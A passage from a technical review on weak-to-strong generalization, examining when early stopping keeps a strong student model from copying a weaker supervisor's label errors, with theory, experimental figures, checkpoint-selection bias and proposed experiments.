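Here *E* is how often the student's predictions differ from the weak labels, α is the supervisor's error rate and *r* is the share of inputs on which the student is not robust. The number *c* measures how well the correctly labelled inputs connect to the wrongly labelled ones. If *c* is 0.85, for example, a group containing half of the correctly labelled inputs must have neighbours among more than 42% of the wrongly labelled ones. The theorem requires α to be below one half, so it does not cover a class that the supervisor mostly mislabels.

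Lang and colleagues tested this on film reviews. Their supervisor was a crude rule that called a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", and negative if "horrible" appeared more often. The student was a linear classifier on text representations from SentenceBERT, a pretrained model. The figures below cover only the reviews that the rule could label, and the student's errors are the worst of five runs.

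| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Rule's error | 11% | 33% |
| Measured *c* | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Student's disagreement with the rule | 12% | 29% |
| Limit on the student's true error | 5% | 37% |
| Student's true error | 4% | 35% |

The limits come from a tighter version of the theorem and correctly indicated an improvement for negative reviews and no guaranteed improvement for positive ones. This is a small test, and Lang and colleagues had to estimate *c* with a heuristic search because computing it exactly is intractable.

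How easily the student can copy the rule's mistakes depends on its representation. A classifier trained only on word counts could put a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative one on "horrible" and zero on everything else, which would reproduce the rule perfectly, with no gain. SentenceBERT places reviews with similar meanings near one another, which makes it harder for a linear classifier to isolate the rule's mistakes.

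*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) takes a related approach for tasks with numerical answers. As Oh and colleagues summarize it, the student's gain over its supervisor grows with its *misfit*, which is how far its answers differ from the supervisor's labels. On this account, a student that matched the labels on every input would have no misfit and so no gain.

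Neither account models how the student changes during training, so neither gives a stopping time. If the student's representation prevents it from fitting the mistakes, more training cannot make it copy them all. But Lang and colleagues say their assumptions cover any reason for an imperfect fit, including limitations of the optimization process. If the student fails to fit the mistakes only because it has not trained for long enough, more training could remove the protection.

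### When stopping should help

Work on randomly wrong labels gives the clearest distinction between runs that benefit from early stopping and runs that do not. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained image networks on 5,600 correctly labelled pictures of cats and dogs and 1,400 pictures of cars randomly labelled "cat" or "dog". Smaller or shallower networks became worse at telling cats from dogs as they memorized the cars. The larger, deeper convolutional networks reached their best accuracy only after fitting every random label, and lost little afterwards.

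They then analysed a kernel method, which predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. The kernel has a linear part of strength *L*, which learns the shared rule, and a remainder of strength *H*, which can fit individual labels. If a share ε of the labels is random, stopping early helps exactly when

*L*/*H* > [π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1]^(−1/2).

The threshold is about 1.03 when 10% of labels are random and 0.55 when 40% are, so more noise makes early stopping useful for more kernels. The number of training examples does not change the threshold, though it affects how much early stopping helps. For the one kernel plotted in detail, the gains marked on the plot are only 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points.

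This result and the regimes Oh and colleagues describe suggest a common explanation. Wrong labels do little harm if the student can fit them using details that have almost no effect on other inputs, but more harm if it must change the features it uses for the task. A supervisor's systematic errors seem more likely to force such a change, because they follow a pattern that recurs across inputs. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's formula assumes errors have no such pattern, so it cannot predict the outcome of a weak-to-strong run.

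The accounts imply the following conditions. Where they concern only the end of training, the benefit from stopping is an inference.

| Account | Student can win without stopping | Stopping should help |
|---|---|---|
| Oh and colleagues | Data is scarce, but there are enough weak labels for benign overfitting | Data is abundant |
| Wu and Sahai | Weak labels are numerous but well below the number of features, and the supervisor's mistakes depend on minor features | Weak labels greatly outnumber features, or the student's features make the mistakes easy to learn |
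| *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism* | The number of labels, or of student features, is in an intermediate range | Labels and features are both plentiful, so the final student is a copy |
| Lang and colleagues | The student stays robust and wrong labels have many correct neighbours | Longer training makes the student less robust |
| Charikar and colleagues | The student cannot fully match the supervisor | Longer training removes the misfit |

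Parameter count is a poor guide to whether a large language model can easily represent a particular mistake. The fact that these models typically have far more parameters than fine-tuning examples is therefore not enough reason to train to the end. Without true labels, a developer cannot easily tell whether a mistake is easy or hard for the model to represent.

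## How much accuracy has stopping early preserved in experiments?

Most of the evidence comes from one set of experiments by Burns and colleagues. Stopping training at the best point, as judged by true labels, raised performance gap recovered (PGR) by about 15 percentage points on language tasks and about 5 on reward modelling. Choosing the stopping point with weak labels, as a developer could actually do, kept about a third of the gain on language tasks. The real gains are probably somewhat smaller, and few later experiments have measured them.

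### The original measurements

The supervisors and students were pretrained models of different sizes from the GPT-4 family. Training length and the stopping rule differed between the three tasks.

| Task | Epochs | Batch size | Stopping rule in the main results | Gain in PGR from true-label stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | 2 | 32 | Weak-label stopping | About 15 points over the end of training, or 10 over weak-label stopping |
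| ChatGPT reward modelling | 1 | 220 | None | About 5 points over the end of training |
| Chess puzzles | 5 | 32 | None | Not reported |

In reward modelling, when the student was far more capable than its supervisor, its accuracy on true labels often rose at first and then began to fall well before the end of its single pass through the data. The student saw no example twice, so the fall is consistent with it learning the rule behind its supervisor's mistakes.

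A separate measurement also suggests that students copied mistakes. Burns and colleagues counted how often the student and supervisor gave the same answer to a test question. On all three tasks, the two agreed often, and in many cases noticeably more often than the supervisor was right. If, for example, a student agrees with its supervisor on 85% of questions and the supervisor is right on only 75%, they must share a wrong answer on at least 10%.

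Late training explains only a small part of the poor results in reward modelling. Students there usually recovered only about 10% of the performance gap. Stopping at the best checkpoint adds 5 points, bringing a typical student to about 15%, so no stopping rule could have recovered the remaining 85% or so. But Burns and colleagues found that the gain from stopping based on true labels added to the gain from extra generative training on the reward-modelling data.

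On the language tasks, true-label stopping raised performance gap recovered (PGR) by about 15 points over training to the end, and weak-label stopping raised it by about 5. Weak-label stopping gained less partly because a model scores higher on a validation set labelled by the supervisor when it copies the supervisor's mistakes.

This fraction is only approximate, because the comparison uses medians across all tasks and supervisor-student pairs. Suppose three students finish with PGRs of 10%, 30% and 50%, and their best checkpoints reach 40%, 35% and 50%. The median rises by 10 points, from 30% to 40%, but the students gain 30, 5 and 0 points, so the median gain is only 5. Medians across all runs also do not show how many runs gained nothing from stopping early because their accuracy kept rising until the last step.

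Burns and colleagues give another 15-point figure that is easy to confuse with this one. True-label stopping beat *weak-label stopping* by about 15 points for pairs with a large supervisor-student gap, and by about 10 points across all pairs. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median PGR under weak-label stopping was about 25%. If the 15-point gain applied to that pair, true-label stopping would raise its PGR to about 40%.

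The published results for the language tasks already include any benefit from weak-label stopping. With this stopping rule, Burns and colleagues report that GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap under a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. A developer who adopts the rule should not expect to add another 5 points to that result.

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* cites these experiments for the claim that early stopping is crucial for a student to surpass its supervisor. They support only the weaker claim that better timing would have increased an advantage most students already had. Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting, including reward modelling and chess, where training always ran to the end.

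### How much accuracy the gains represent

The gain in accuracy equals the gain in PGR multiplied by the difference between the ceiling's accuracy and the supervisor's. If they differ by 30 percentage points, a 15-point gain in PGR adds 4.5 points of accuracy. If they differ by 10, a 5-point gain in PGR adds half a point, or one more correct answer in every 200 questions.

Burns and colleagues summarise the gains from stopping early only as median PGR. These medians do not convert to a single accuracy figure, because the accuracy gap varies between tasks and pairs of models. Other experiments show how much the conversion can vary. Shi and colleagues trained large open models on smaller models' answers to two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (grade-school questions) and the harder MATH. They report both accuracy and PGR for several versions of each student, so readers can calculate the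 accuracy gap.

| Student and supervisor | Test | Gap between ceiling and supervisor | Value of 5 points of PGR | Value of 15 points of PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B and Llama 3 8B Instruct | GSM8K | 5.6 points | 0.3 points | 0.8 points |
| Deepseek 67B and Deepseek 7B Chat | MATH | 8.2 points | 0.4 points | 1.2 points |
| Deepseek 67B and Deepseek 7B Chat | GSM8K | 27.3 points | 1.4 points | 4.1 points |

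The last two columns are conversions and do not measure what stopping early would have achieved on these tasks. They show that the same gain in PGR can correspond to five times as much accuracy for one pair of models as for another. The size of the test sets also limits how precisely anyone could measure such gains. The MATH test here has 500 questions, so 1.2 points of accuracy is six questions.

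### Why the gains are probably too high

Burns and colleagues tested true-label stopping by choosing the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on the test set and reporting that same accuracy. The final checkpoint is one of the candidates, so the measured gain over it cannot be negative. Fluctuations in the scores can produce a gain even if the student did not really get worse later in training.

If ten checkpoints of a student all have a true accuracy of 70% and the test has 1,000 questions, each measured score has a standard error of about 1.4 points. If the errors were independent, the highest of the ten scores would average about 72.2%, so stopping at that checkpoint would appear to gain 2.2 points. With a gap of 30 points between supervisor and ceiling, that is about 7 points of PGR. Real checkpoints of one student answer most questions the same way, so their errors are correlated and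 the bias is smaller.

Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested whether choosing a checkpoint improves results on new questions in ordinary fine-tuning, where there is no weak supervisor. They began with 75 training runs, mostly on mathematics, using open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Each run had 10 to 31 checkpoints. The median difference between the best and worst checkpoints within a run was 3.5 points of accuracy, so the choice of checkpoint appeared to matter a good deal.

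Chang and colleagues then chose checkpoints as a careful developer would, using a validation set with correct answers, and scored them on separate test questions. The table shows the gain in accuracy over the final checkpoint.

| Training runs | Validation examples | Gain over the final checkpoint | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 on mathematics | 305–313 | +0.01 points | −0.33 to +0.35 |
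| 12 on commonsense questions | 1,024 | +0.09 points | −0.06 to +0.22 |

Both intervals include zero, so this kind of selection may help slightly, hurt slightly or make no difference. Using the full validation set instead of 32 examples improved the selected checkpoint by 0.32 points in mathematics and 0.87 in commonsense, but mostly by helping the developer avoid checkpoints worse than the final one. Selecting the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, instead of the highest accuracy, gave a model worse than the final one by 0.70 points in mathematics and 0.96 in commonsense.

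Despite these results, the gains Burns and colleagues found might still hold on new questions. A strong student has a reason to get worse late in training that an ordinary model lacks, since it can keep learning its supervisor's mistakes. Chance also doesn't easily explain where the falls occurred. An error of one accuracy point changes PGR most when the supervisor and the ceiling are close in accuracy, so if chance were responsible, the largest apparent gains should occur there. But Burns and colleagues saw the clearest falls when the student was much more capable than its supervisor, where the accuracy gap is usually wide.

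The size of the bias in their experiments is unknown, though they expect it to be slight. A one-point bias in accuracy would shift PGR by about 3 points if the accuracy gap were 30 points, and by 10 points if it were 10. The bias would be smaller with a larger test set or fewer checkpoints. The same bias would make up a larger share of the 5-point gain in reward modelling than of the 15-point gain on language tasks.

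The bias also affects the comparison between the two stopping rules, because true-label stopping uses the test set to choose a checkpoint, while weak-label stopping uses a validation set. Part of the 10-point difference between them may therefore come from this bias and not from mistakes in the weak labels. If, for example, 3 of the 15 points were due to luck, the real gain available would be 12 points, and weak-label stopping would have kept 5 of them, or about 42%. A fairer comparison would choose both checkpoints on the same validation questions, one with true labels and the other with weak labels, and then score both on a separate test set.

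### Later experiments on open models

The GPT-4 family and the ChatGPT reward data are not public, so other researchers cannot repeat these runs exactly. Few published experiments on open language models track a student's true accuracy during fine-tuning. The most relevant one is in *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), which tests the effect of training for more epochs.

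The task was reward modelling on a public dataset, CAI-Harmless. The supervisor was trained on 4,000 examples with true labels and then labelled another 4,000 for the students. A further 4,000 served as the test set. Pythia-70M supervised Pythia students with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, and GPT-2-Base supervised GPT-2-Medium, GPT-2-Large and GPT-2-XL.

In both model families, the students' accuracy fell towards their supervisor's as they trained for more epochs. GPT-2-XL, the largest student in its family, fell below its supervisor's 90.95%, so the length of training determined whether it beat its supervisor. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* attributes the drop to the model's greater capacity to fit the weak labels.

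The result confirms the direction of the effect on models that anyone can download, but little accuracy was at stake. The supervisors scored 92.45% and 90.95%, so even a perfect student could have beaten them by only 7.6 and 9.1 points. At these accuracies, a single score on 4,000 test examples has a standard error of about 0.4 points. One point of accuracy would equal at least 11 points of PGR here, so PGR would make the changes look much larger. The models are also very small by current standards, and the experiment covers only one dataset.

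The one benefit of longer training was better calibration. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. As the students trained for more epochs, their accuracy fell, but their calibration error also fell because they were becoming more like their supervisor, which was better calibrated. Stopping early on this task therefore gave a more accurate student with less reliable confidence, a tradeoff for anyone who uses the student's probabilities as well as its answers.

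A theorem in the same paper explains why the student's error moves towards the supervisor's. Let *D*(*P*, *Q*) be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the probabilities *Q* are from the probabilities *P*. Then

|*D*(truth, student) − *D*(truth, supervisor)| ≤ *C* √*D*(supervisor, student),

where *C* is a constant. Training on weak labels reduces the divergence on the right, so the student's error has less and less room to differ from its supervisor's. The limit applies in both directions. It restricts how much better the student can be, but also allows it to be slightly worse, as GPT-2-XL was. A separate theorem sets a similar limit on how far the student's calibration error can differ from its supervisor's.

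Other experiments on open models used some form of early stopping or short training without measuring its effect on accuracy. EleutherAI trained Llama 3 8B for three epochs on labels from Qwen1.5 0.5B and chose the checkpoint by weak-label stopping. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets where there was room to improve, but EleutherAI did not report how the chosen checkpoint compared with the final one or with the one that scored best on true labels.

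EleutherAI tried to reduce overfitting indirectly by relabelling the training data with the trained student's own answers, training a fresh copy of the student on those labels, and repeating the process. If the first student had learned only some of its supervisor's mistakes, the second might have learned fewer. Performance did not consistently improve. EleutherAI suggests that plain weak-to-strong training may already draw out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks, in which case better stopping could add little.

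EleutherAI acknowledges that this conclusion may not hold for larger models. Its student had 16 times as many parameters as the supervisor, or about 250 times as much pretraining compute by EleutherAI's rough rule that compute grows with the square of the number of parameters. In the original experiments, pretraining compute varied by a factor of about ten million across the models, and accuracy fell most clearly when the gap between student and supervisor was large.

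*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* reports a much larger experiment. It fine-tunes 154 pretraining checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B on weak labels, each for one epoch to limit overfitting, and then measures their accuracy. The results therefore show how the student's starting point affects accuracy, but not how accuracy changes during fine-tuning. The fine-tuning also adjusts only a linear layer on top of the frozen model, which gives the student less freedom to learn its supervisor's mistakes than full fine-tuning would.

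The same paper does follow training over time in a simulation with artificial data. Students that started close enough to the correct solution quickly became more accurate than their supervisor, then levelled off, and their error slowly rose back towards the supervisor's over 2,000 steps. Students that started far from the solution never beat the supervisor, so no stopping time would have helped them.

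Shi and colleagues report results for larger open models and attribute weak performance to students overfitting wrong labels. In their plain weak-to-strong run on GSM8K, Llama 3 70B reached 75.2% accuracy, about 0.4 points above its supervisor, with a PGR of only 7%. These figures are for the student at the end of training. Stopping early would have helped only if the student had been more accurate at some earlier point, which can't be determined from these figures.

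## Does the time to stop come sooner for larger students?

The training curves in the original experiments suggest that larger students should be stopped sooner. In reward modelling, Burns and colleagues found that the student's accuracy on true labels typically rose until the last step when the supervisor-student gap was small, but often peaked and began to fall well before the end of the single epoch when the gap was large. Students on the language tasks overfitted in a similar way.

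These curves cannot show whether the peak comes earlier because the student is larger or because the supervisor is weaker. Burns and colleagues group them by the gap in pretraining compute between student and supervisor. A student with 1,000 times its supervisor's compute could be a very large model with a mid-sized supervisor, or a mid-sized model with a tiny one. Another of their reward-modelling plots separates the supervisors, but it gives only each student's best and final accuracy, not the step at which the best accuracy occurred.

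### How a weaker supervisor could bring the peak forward

In the mathematical model that Oliveira and Paquette analyse, a weaker supervisor is enough to make the useful window end sooner. The supervisor and student networks both have a fixed, random first layer, and training adjusts only their output weights. The task is to learn a pattern over *d*-dimensional inputs, and the pattern's *degree* measures how complicated it is.

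The student learns the simple components of its supervisor's answers first. Learning the components of degree *k* takes roughly *d*^(*k*+1) training time, ignoring a logarithmic factor. The supervisor's mistakes are concentrated near the highest degree it has enough units to represent, so a student that trains long enough to learn that degree copies them.

The table shows what happens when the true pattern has degree 2. It skips degrees 3 and 5 because these networks have no components of those degrees.

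| Student stops after learning | Supervisor with *d*³ units | Supervisor with *d*⁵ units |
|---|---|---|
| Degree 2 | Student has much lower error | Student has much lower error |
| Degree 4 | Student's error is similar to the supervisor's | Student has much lower error |
| Degree 6 | Student's error is similar to the supervisor's | Student's error is similar to the supervisor's |

With 10-dimensional inputs, for example, the two supervisors would have 1,000 and 100,000 units, and learning degree 4 would take roughly 100 times as long as learning degree 2. The results are for the limit of large *d*, so these numbers only illustrate the scale. Replacing the stronger supervisor with the weaker one closes the useful window sooner, even though the student is infinitely wide in both columns.

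Oliveira and Paquette do not vary the student's size. They expect their results to hold for any finite student large enough to learn the target, but leave the analysis to future work. If they are right, enlarging a student that can already learn the target would hardly move the window in this model.

A weaker supervisor may also make different kinds of mistakes, which can greatly change the best time to stop even when accuracy is the same. Burns and colleagues tested this by creating several sets of labels with the same error rate. With a real weak model's errors, students often generalized well at first and then learned the errors. When the wrong labels were all on the longest questions, students overfit much faster. When the errors were random, generalization often improved throughout training.

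Whether a student copies a mistake also depends on how the two models fit together. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, make this precise for students that fit a linear model to fixed features. With a single supervisor, the fully trained student's squared error is

(part of the target its features cannot represent) + (part of the supervisor's error its features can represent).

The student filters out the part of the supervisor's error that it cannot represent. In one example, the weak supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in each of two settings, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The settings differ only in whether the largest component of the supervisors' error lies outside what the student can represent.

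The formula implies that extra features can both help and hurt the student. A larger student that has all the features of a smaller one and some new ones misses no more of the target, and perhaps less, but it also inherits at least as much of the supervisor's error. Its accuracy could improve or worsen, depending on which change is bigger. Pretrained language models fit this description less closely, since a larger model may represent the same text quite differently instead of just adding features.

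### Larger students agree less with their supervisor's mistakes

Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed less with their supervisor on language tasks, chess and reward modelling, especially on questions that the supervisor had answered wrongly. The decline also appeared when they measured agreement by cross-entropy loss, which takes the models' confidence into account. If larger students learned their supervisor's mistakes faster, one might instead expect them to agree with more of those mistakes by the end of training.

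They call this result surprising, because training rewarded every student for imitating its supervisor and the larger students had more capacity to do so. They suggest that a pretrained model has difficulty fitting the errors of a smaller pretrained model, at least when fine-tuning data is limited. They cite similar findings from distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's predictions. Students often failed to match their teachers closely despite having enough capacity.

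The paper's discussion of this result says that the language-task students were trained without early stopping, but its appendix says that they were trained with weak-label stopping. The inconsistency probably matters little, because weak-label stopping should, if anything, increase agreement. Agreement also fell with student size in the chess and reward-modelling runs, which had no early stopping.

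The chess results also show that disagreeing with a wrong supervisor does not always help when there are more than two possible answers, because a student can replace one bad move with another. For a given supervisor, larger students agreed with it less often but also recovered a smaller share of the performance gap. Some students with much weaker supervisors even finished less accurate than the same pretrained model without fine-tuning.

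### Do the two findings conflict?

The accuracy curves track one student during training, while the agreement results compare students of different sizes after training. A large student can get worse as it copies more of its supervisor's mistakes and still finish with fewer copied mistakes than a small student.

An invented example shows how. One supervisor answers 100 yes-or-no questions, getting 60 right and 40 wrong, and supervises two students.

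| | Smaller student, midway | Smaller student, end | Larger student, midway | Larger student, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the supervisor where it is right (of 60) | 48 | 54 | 54 | 57 |
| Matches the supervisor where it is wrong (of 40) | 27 | 28 | 14 | 23 |
| Agreement with the supervisor | 75% | 82% | 68% | 80% |
| Accuracy on true labels | 61% | 66% | 80% | 74% |

The smaller student improves until the end of training, so there is no reason to stop its training early. The larger one loses 6 points after its peak because it comes to share nine more of the supervisor's wrong answers. Even so, it finishes with five fewer of those wrong answers than the smaller student and agrees with the supervisor less overall. The table shows both patterns that Burns and colleagues observed.

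Agreement also overstates copying, because two models can make the same mistake independently. Some questions are hard for both, and models with similar pretraining may share misconceptions. This overlap would exist even if both models had trained only on true labels.

Suppose a copy of each student is trained on true labels, and that of the 40 questions the supervisor got wrong, the smaller copy gets 26 wrong and the larger copy gets 8 wrong. Weak labels would then account for at most about 2 of the 28 mistakes the smaller student shares with the supervisor, but up to 15 of the larger student's 23. Weak supervision may therefore have caused more of the larger student's shared mistakes, even though the larger student has fewer of them in total.

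Agreement with the supervisor falls as students get larger. This could mean that larger students resist copying, that they make fewer mistakes of their own, or both. Burns and colleagues plot agreement only for students trained on weak labels, so their results cannot separate these explanations. Comparing each student with a copy trained on true labels would help, although it would still count some mistakes as copied when they were not. For instance, a student trained on weak labels may get a question wrong because it learned the task less well from noisy labels.

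*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) measures how similar the two models are before weak-to-strong training begins. It covers 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks, with supervisors of 1–3 billion parameters and students of 7–9 billion. Li and Cai cite work from the same year as finding that gains depend on how well the two models complement each other, as well as on their accuracy. Similarity before training gives a baseline for the mistakes a pair already shares, but an untuned student may make different mistakes from one trained on true labels.

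Shared mistakes also make the peak harder to see in small students. In the example, the smaller model would get 26 of those 40 questions wrong even with correct training labels, so copying the supervisor perfectly could add only 14 errors, compared with 32 for the larger model. A small student might therefore learn the supervisor's mistakes just as quickly as a large one without any visible fall in accuracy, because it keeps improving on other questions. A missing peak does not show that the student started copying later.

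### Does model size change the speed of memorization?

The most direct evidence comes from the GPT-2 runs in *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, where three students shared one supervisor and the largest student's accuracy fell below the supervisor's. The largest student may have peaked earlier than the smaller ones, or it may only have fallen further after its peak.

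*Latent Taxonomies* (2026) measured how quickly models of different sizes memorize, although not from a weak supervisor's labels. It continued the pretraining of Pythia models and found that larger ones memorized faster. In the first 1,000 steps, the larger models were also slower to generalize correctly along a taxonomy, for example by applying what they had learned about one kind of animal to related kinds. If weak-to-strong students behaved the same way, larger ones would start to copy mistakes sooner and learn the task later, so the useful window for stopping would be narrower.

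But a larger network can memorize faster and still end up at least as accurate. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* trained two-layer networks with 17 to 4,097 hidden units on arithmetic, and the larger ones memorized faster. Once networks were large enough to fit all the training answers, including the wrong ones, further increases in size generally maintained or improved their final accuracy on new problems. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's larger image networks also reached their best accuracy only after fitting every random label.

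*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization* (2022) conjectures that models with higher accuracy on correctly labelled data take longer to fit random labels, because they tend to keep their existing predictions. In one test, two models were trained on a single wrongly labelled example, and the more accurate one was more resistant to memorizing it. Larger pretrained students often start with more knowledge of the task, so this resistance could help explain why they agree with fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. The effect might be weaker for systematic errors, which the student can learn as a rule instead of one at a time.

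Several fine-tuning experiments found no clear effect of model size. *TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied how language models memorize private details such as phone numbers and patients' diagnoses. Across the Pythia models tested, size had no consistent effect on memorization at the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. Memorization kept increasing with training beyond that checkpoint, often for about ten times as many epochs, before levelling off.

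*NoiseBench* repeated its comparison of real and simulated label errors with a smaller model, DistilRoBERTa, and found the same patterns as with XLM-RoBERTa-Large. For these two models, the kind of error had a clearer effect on when memorization began than model size did.

Final scores do not show a simple trend with size either. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* trained three models on film or business reviews after reversing some of the sentiment labels.

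| Model | Accuracy with correct labels | Accuracy with 40% reversed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 91.3% | 75.5% | 15.8 points |
| Qwen2, 0.5 billion | 94.4% | 57.7% | 36.7 points |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 94.1% | 85.1% | 9.0 points |

The middle-sized model lost the most. But the three models come from different families, and the two larger ones were fine-tuned with a method that updates far fewer parameters. The scores also come from the end of training, so they don't show when accuracy peaked.

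Learning rate makes these comparisons harder still. It controls how far the parameters move at each step, and larger models may need a different value from smaller ones. *Democratizing AI* (2025) used the same training settings for models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. After six passes over a set of documents, models with up to 13 billion parameters had memorized less than 1% of them on average, while two 70-billion-parameter models had memorized 47% and 67%. But the 405-billion-parameter model memorized more slowly than the 70-billion-parameter ones. The paper suggests this was probably because the shared settings did not suit a model of that size.

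Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* that learning rate alone can change when perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model, starts to rise. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on worked solutions to mathematics problems and tracked its perplexity on the reference solutions to test problems. Perplexity rose sooner at higher learning rates. At a tenth of the learning rate, it rose later but reached a similar level after 20 epochs. Accuracy stayed above 70% despite the increase. A comparison of student sizes would therefore need to track accuracy directly and check several learning rates for each size.

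### An experiment that would settle the question

The basic design is to keep one supervisor and vary only the student:

1. Train one supervisor, record its weak labels once and give the same labels to every student.
2. Fine-tune at least five sizes of student from one model family, with the same pretraining data and fine-tuning method. The open Pythia models would suit this, since they come in many sizes.
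3. Tune the learning rate separately for each size, using a different set of examples with true labels. Then repeat the weak-label runs at several rates around the chosen one, with several random seeds.
4. Save many checkpoints per epoch and record the step at which accuracy on true labels peaks.
5. Train another copy of each student on true labels, and a third on labels with the same number of random errors. The second copy shows which mistakes the student would make anyway, and the third shows how much wrong labels interfere with learning when there is no rule to copy.

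A matching series would keep one student and vary the supervisor. Together, the two series would separate the explanations that the original curves combine.

| Larger students, same supervisor | Same student, weaker supervisors | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Peak comes earlier | Peak does not move | Student size |
| Peak does not move | Peak comes earlier | Supervisor weakness |
| Peak comes earlier | Peak comes earlier | Both |
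| Peak does not move | Peak does not move | Something else, such as the kind of mistakes |

The measured peak step would be noisy, because accuracy often changes little around its maximum. With 4,000 test questions and an accuracy of 75%, a single score has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so many neighbouring checkpoints could be the best. Researchers would do better to report a range of plausible peak steps for each run and check whether the ranges shift consistently with student size.

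They would also need to distinguish faster copying from faster learning. A larger student might learn both the task and the mistakes in half as many steps, which would halve the time to peak accuracy without changing the order in which it learned them. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compare runs at different learning rates by plotting memorization against the training loss reached, and the same approach would work here. If accuracy peaked at the same training loss for students of every size, the larger ones would need fewer steps but would be no more prone to copying. If it peaked at a higher training loss for larger students, they would start to lose accuracy at an earlier stage of learning.

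## How can one decide when to stop without true labels?

A developer who had plenty of true labels would train on them. In the situation weak-to-strong experiments imitate, the developer has the weak labels, the student's own predictions, experience with smaller models and perhaps a few answers that experts have checked. Each can supply a stopping rule, but every rule rests on an assumption that is hard to verify. Theoretical stopping times can't replace these rules, because they depend on quantities nobody observes, such as the signal strengths in Oh and colleagues' model.

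### Why agreement with the supervisor can mislead

Using the weak supervisor's labels to decide when to stop can select the worse of two checkpoints. Suppose the supervisor labels 1,000 held-out yes-or-no questions, 700 of them correctly, and the developer uses these labels to compare two checkpoints of the student.

| | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the supervisor where it is right (of 700) | 640 | 650 |
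| Matches the supervisor where it is wrong (of 300) | 160 | 210 |
| Agreement with the supervisor | 80% | 86% |
| Accuracy on true labels | 78% | 74% |

Checkpoint A answers 640 + 140 = 780 questions correctly and checkpoint B answers 650 + 90 = 740, where the second number in each sum counts the questions on which the checkpoint correctly contradicts the supervisor. Weak-label stopping selects B, which is 4 points less accurate.

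At B, the student matches 10 more of the supervisor's right answers and 50 more of its wrong ones than at A. Agreement rises by 10 + 50 = 60 questions, while the number of correct answers falls by 50 − 10 = 40. A larger validation set would not help, because with 100,000 questions the developer would know both agreement figures almost exactly and would still choose B.

Random mistakes would not cause this problem. Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, studied the same rule for ordinary classifiers trained on partly wrong labels. Suppose a task has *c* classes and a share η of the labels are wrong, with the errors spread evenly and at random. If a model's true error rate is *E*, its rate of disagreement with the labels is

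*D* = *E* (1 − *c*η/(*c* − 1)) + η.

For two classes and 30% wrong labels, this becomes *D* = 0.4*E* + 0.3. A checkpoint with A's accuracy of 78% would agree with 61.2% of the labels, and one with B's accuracy of 74% would agree with 59.6%. The rule would now pick A. The difference shrinks from 4 points to 1.6, so the developer would need about six times as many examples to detect it, but weak labels are easy to produce.

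Toner and Storkey prove that evenly spread random errors are the only kind for which the rule is guaranteed to work with every dataset and every set of candidate models. The errors must also be rare enough that the right label remains the most likely one.

In practice, the rule worked far more often than this theory suggests. Toner and Storkey tested it on ten image datasets with artificial label errors, using six loss functions and stopping after ten epochs without improvement. Stopping on wrong labels did as well as stopping on true ones, or had an overlapping uncertainty range, in 93% of these settings, and it beat training to the end in 75%. On one version of CIFAR-10, though, with all six loss functions, training to the end gave higher average accuracy than even true-label stopping, probably because ten epochs of patience was too short.

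These results depend on a condition that Toner and Storkey call *class-preserving* noise, meaning that the right answer remains the most likely label for every input. When they raised the error rate on two of the datasets, stopping on wrong labels matched stopping on true labels until the noise broke this condition, and then the two diverged immediately.

A weak supervisor breaks the condition on every question it gets wrong. A single model normally gives the same answer each time it sees the same question, so if that answer is wrong, the wrong label is also the most likely one. Toner and Storkey's example of a suitable use is a dataset labelled by a mixed group of novices and experts, where the right answer could still be the most common one for each item.

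Agreement with the supervisor on held-out questions can still reveal ordinary overfitting, because it falls when the student memorizes accidental details of individual training examples and gets worse at predicting the supervisor's answers to new questions. But agreement rises if the student learns the rule behind the supervisor's mistakes. This may be why weak-label stopping kept about a third of the available gain on Burns and colleagues' language tasks but missed the rest.

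### What EleutherAI's results show about the rule

EleutherAI trained its student, Llama 3 8B, for up to three epochs on labels from its supervisor, Qwen1.5 0.5B. It kept the checkpoint with the highest area under the ROC curve (ROC AUC), measured against a separate set of the supervisor's predictions.

The choice of measure can affect which checkpoint a developer keeps. ROC AUC, for example, depends only on how the student ranks the examples, so raising all the student's probabilities without changing their order could change its accuracy at a fixed cutoff but not its ROC AUC. *Don't stop me now* (2026) compares selection on three loss functions with selection on accuracy and two related scores for ordinary classifiers. In Burns and colleagues' language experiments, the stopping rule used accuracy against weak labels.

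However, no choice of measure removes the underlying problem. If a student learns to rank answers by word overlap, as its supervisor does, both its agreement with the supervisor's predictions and its ROC AUC against them will improve.

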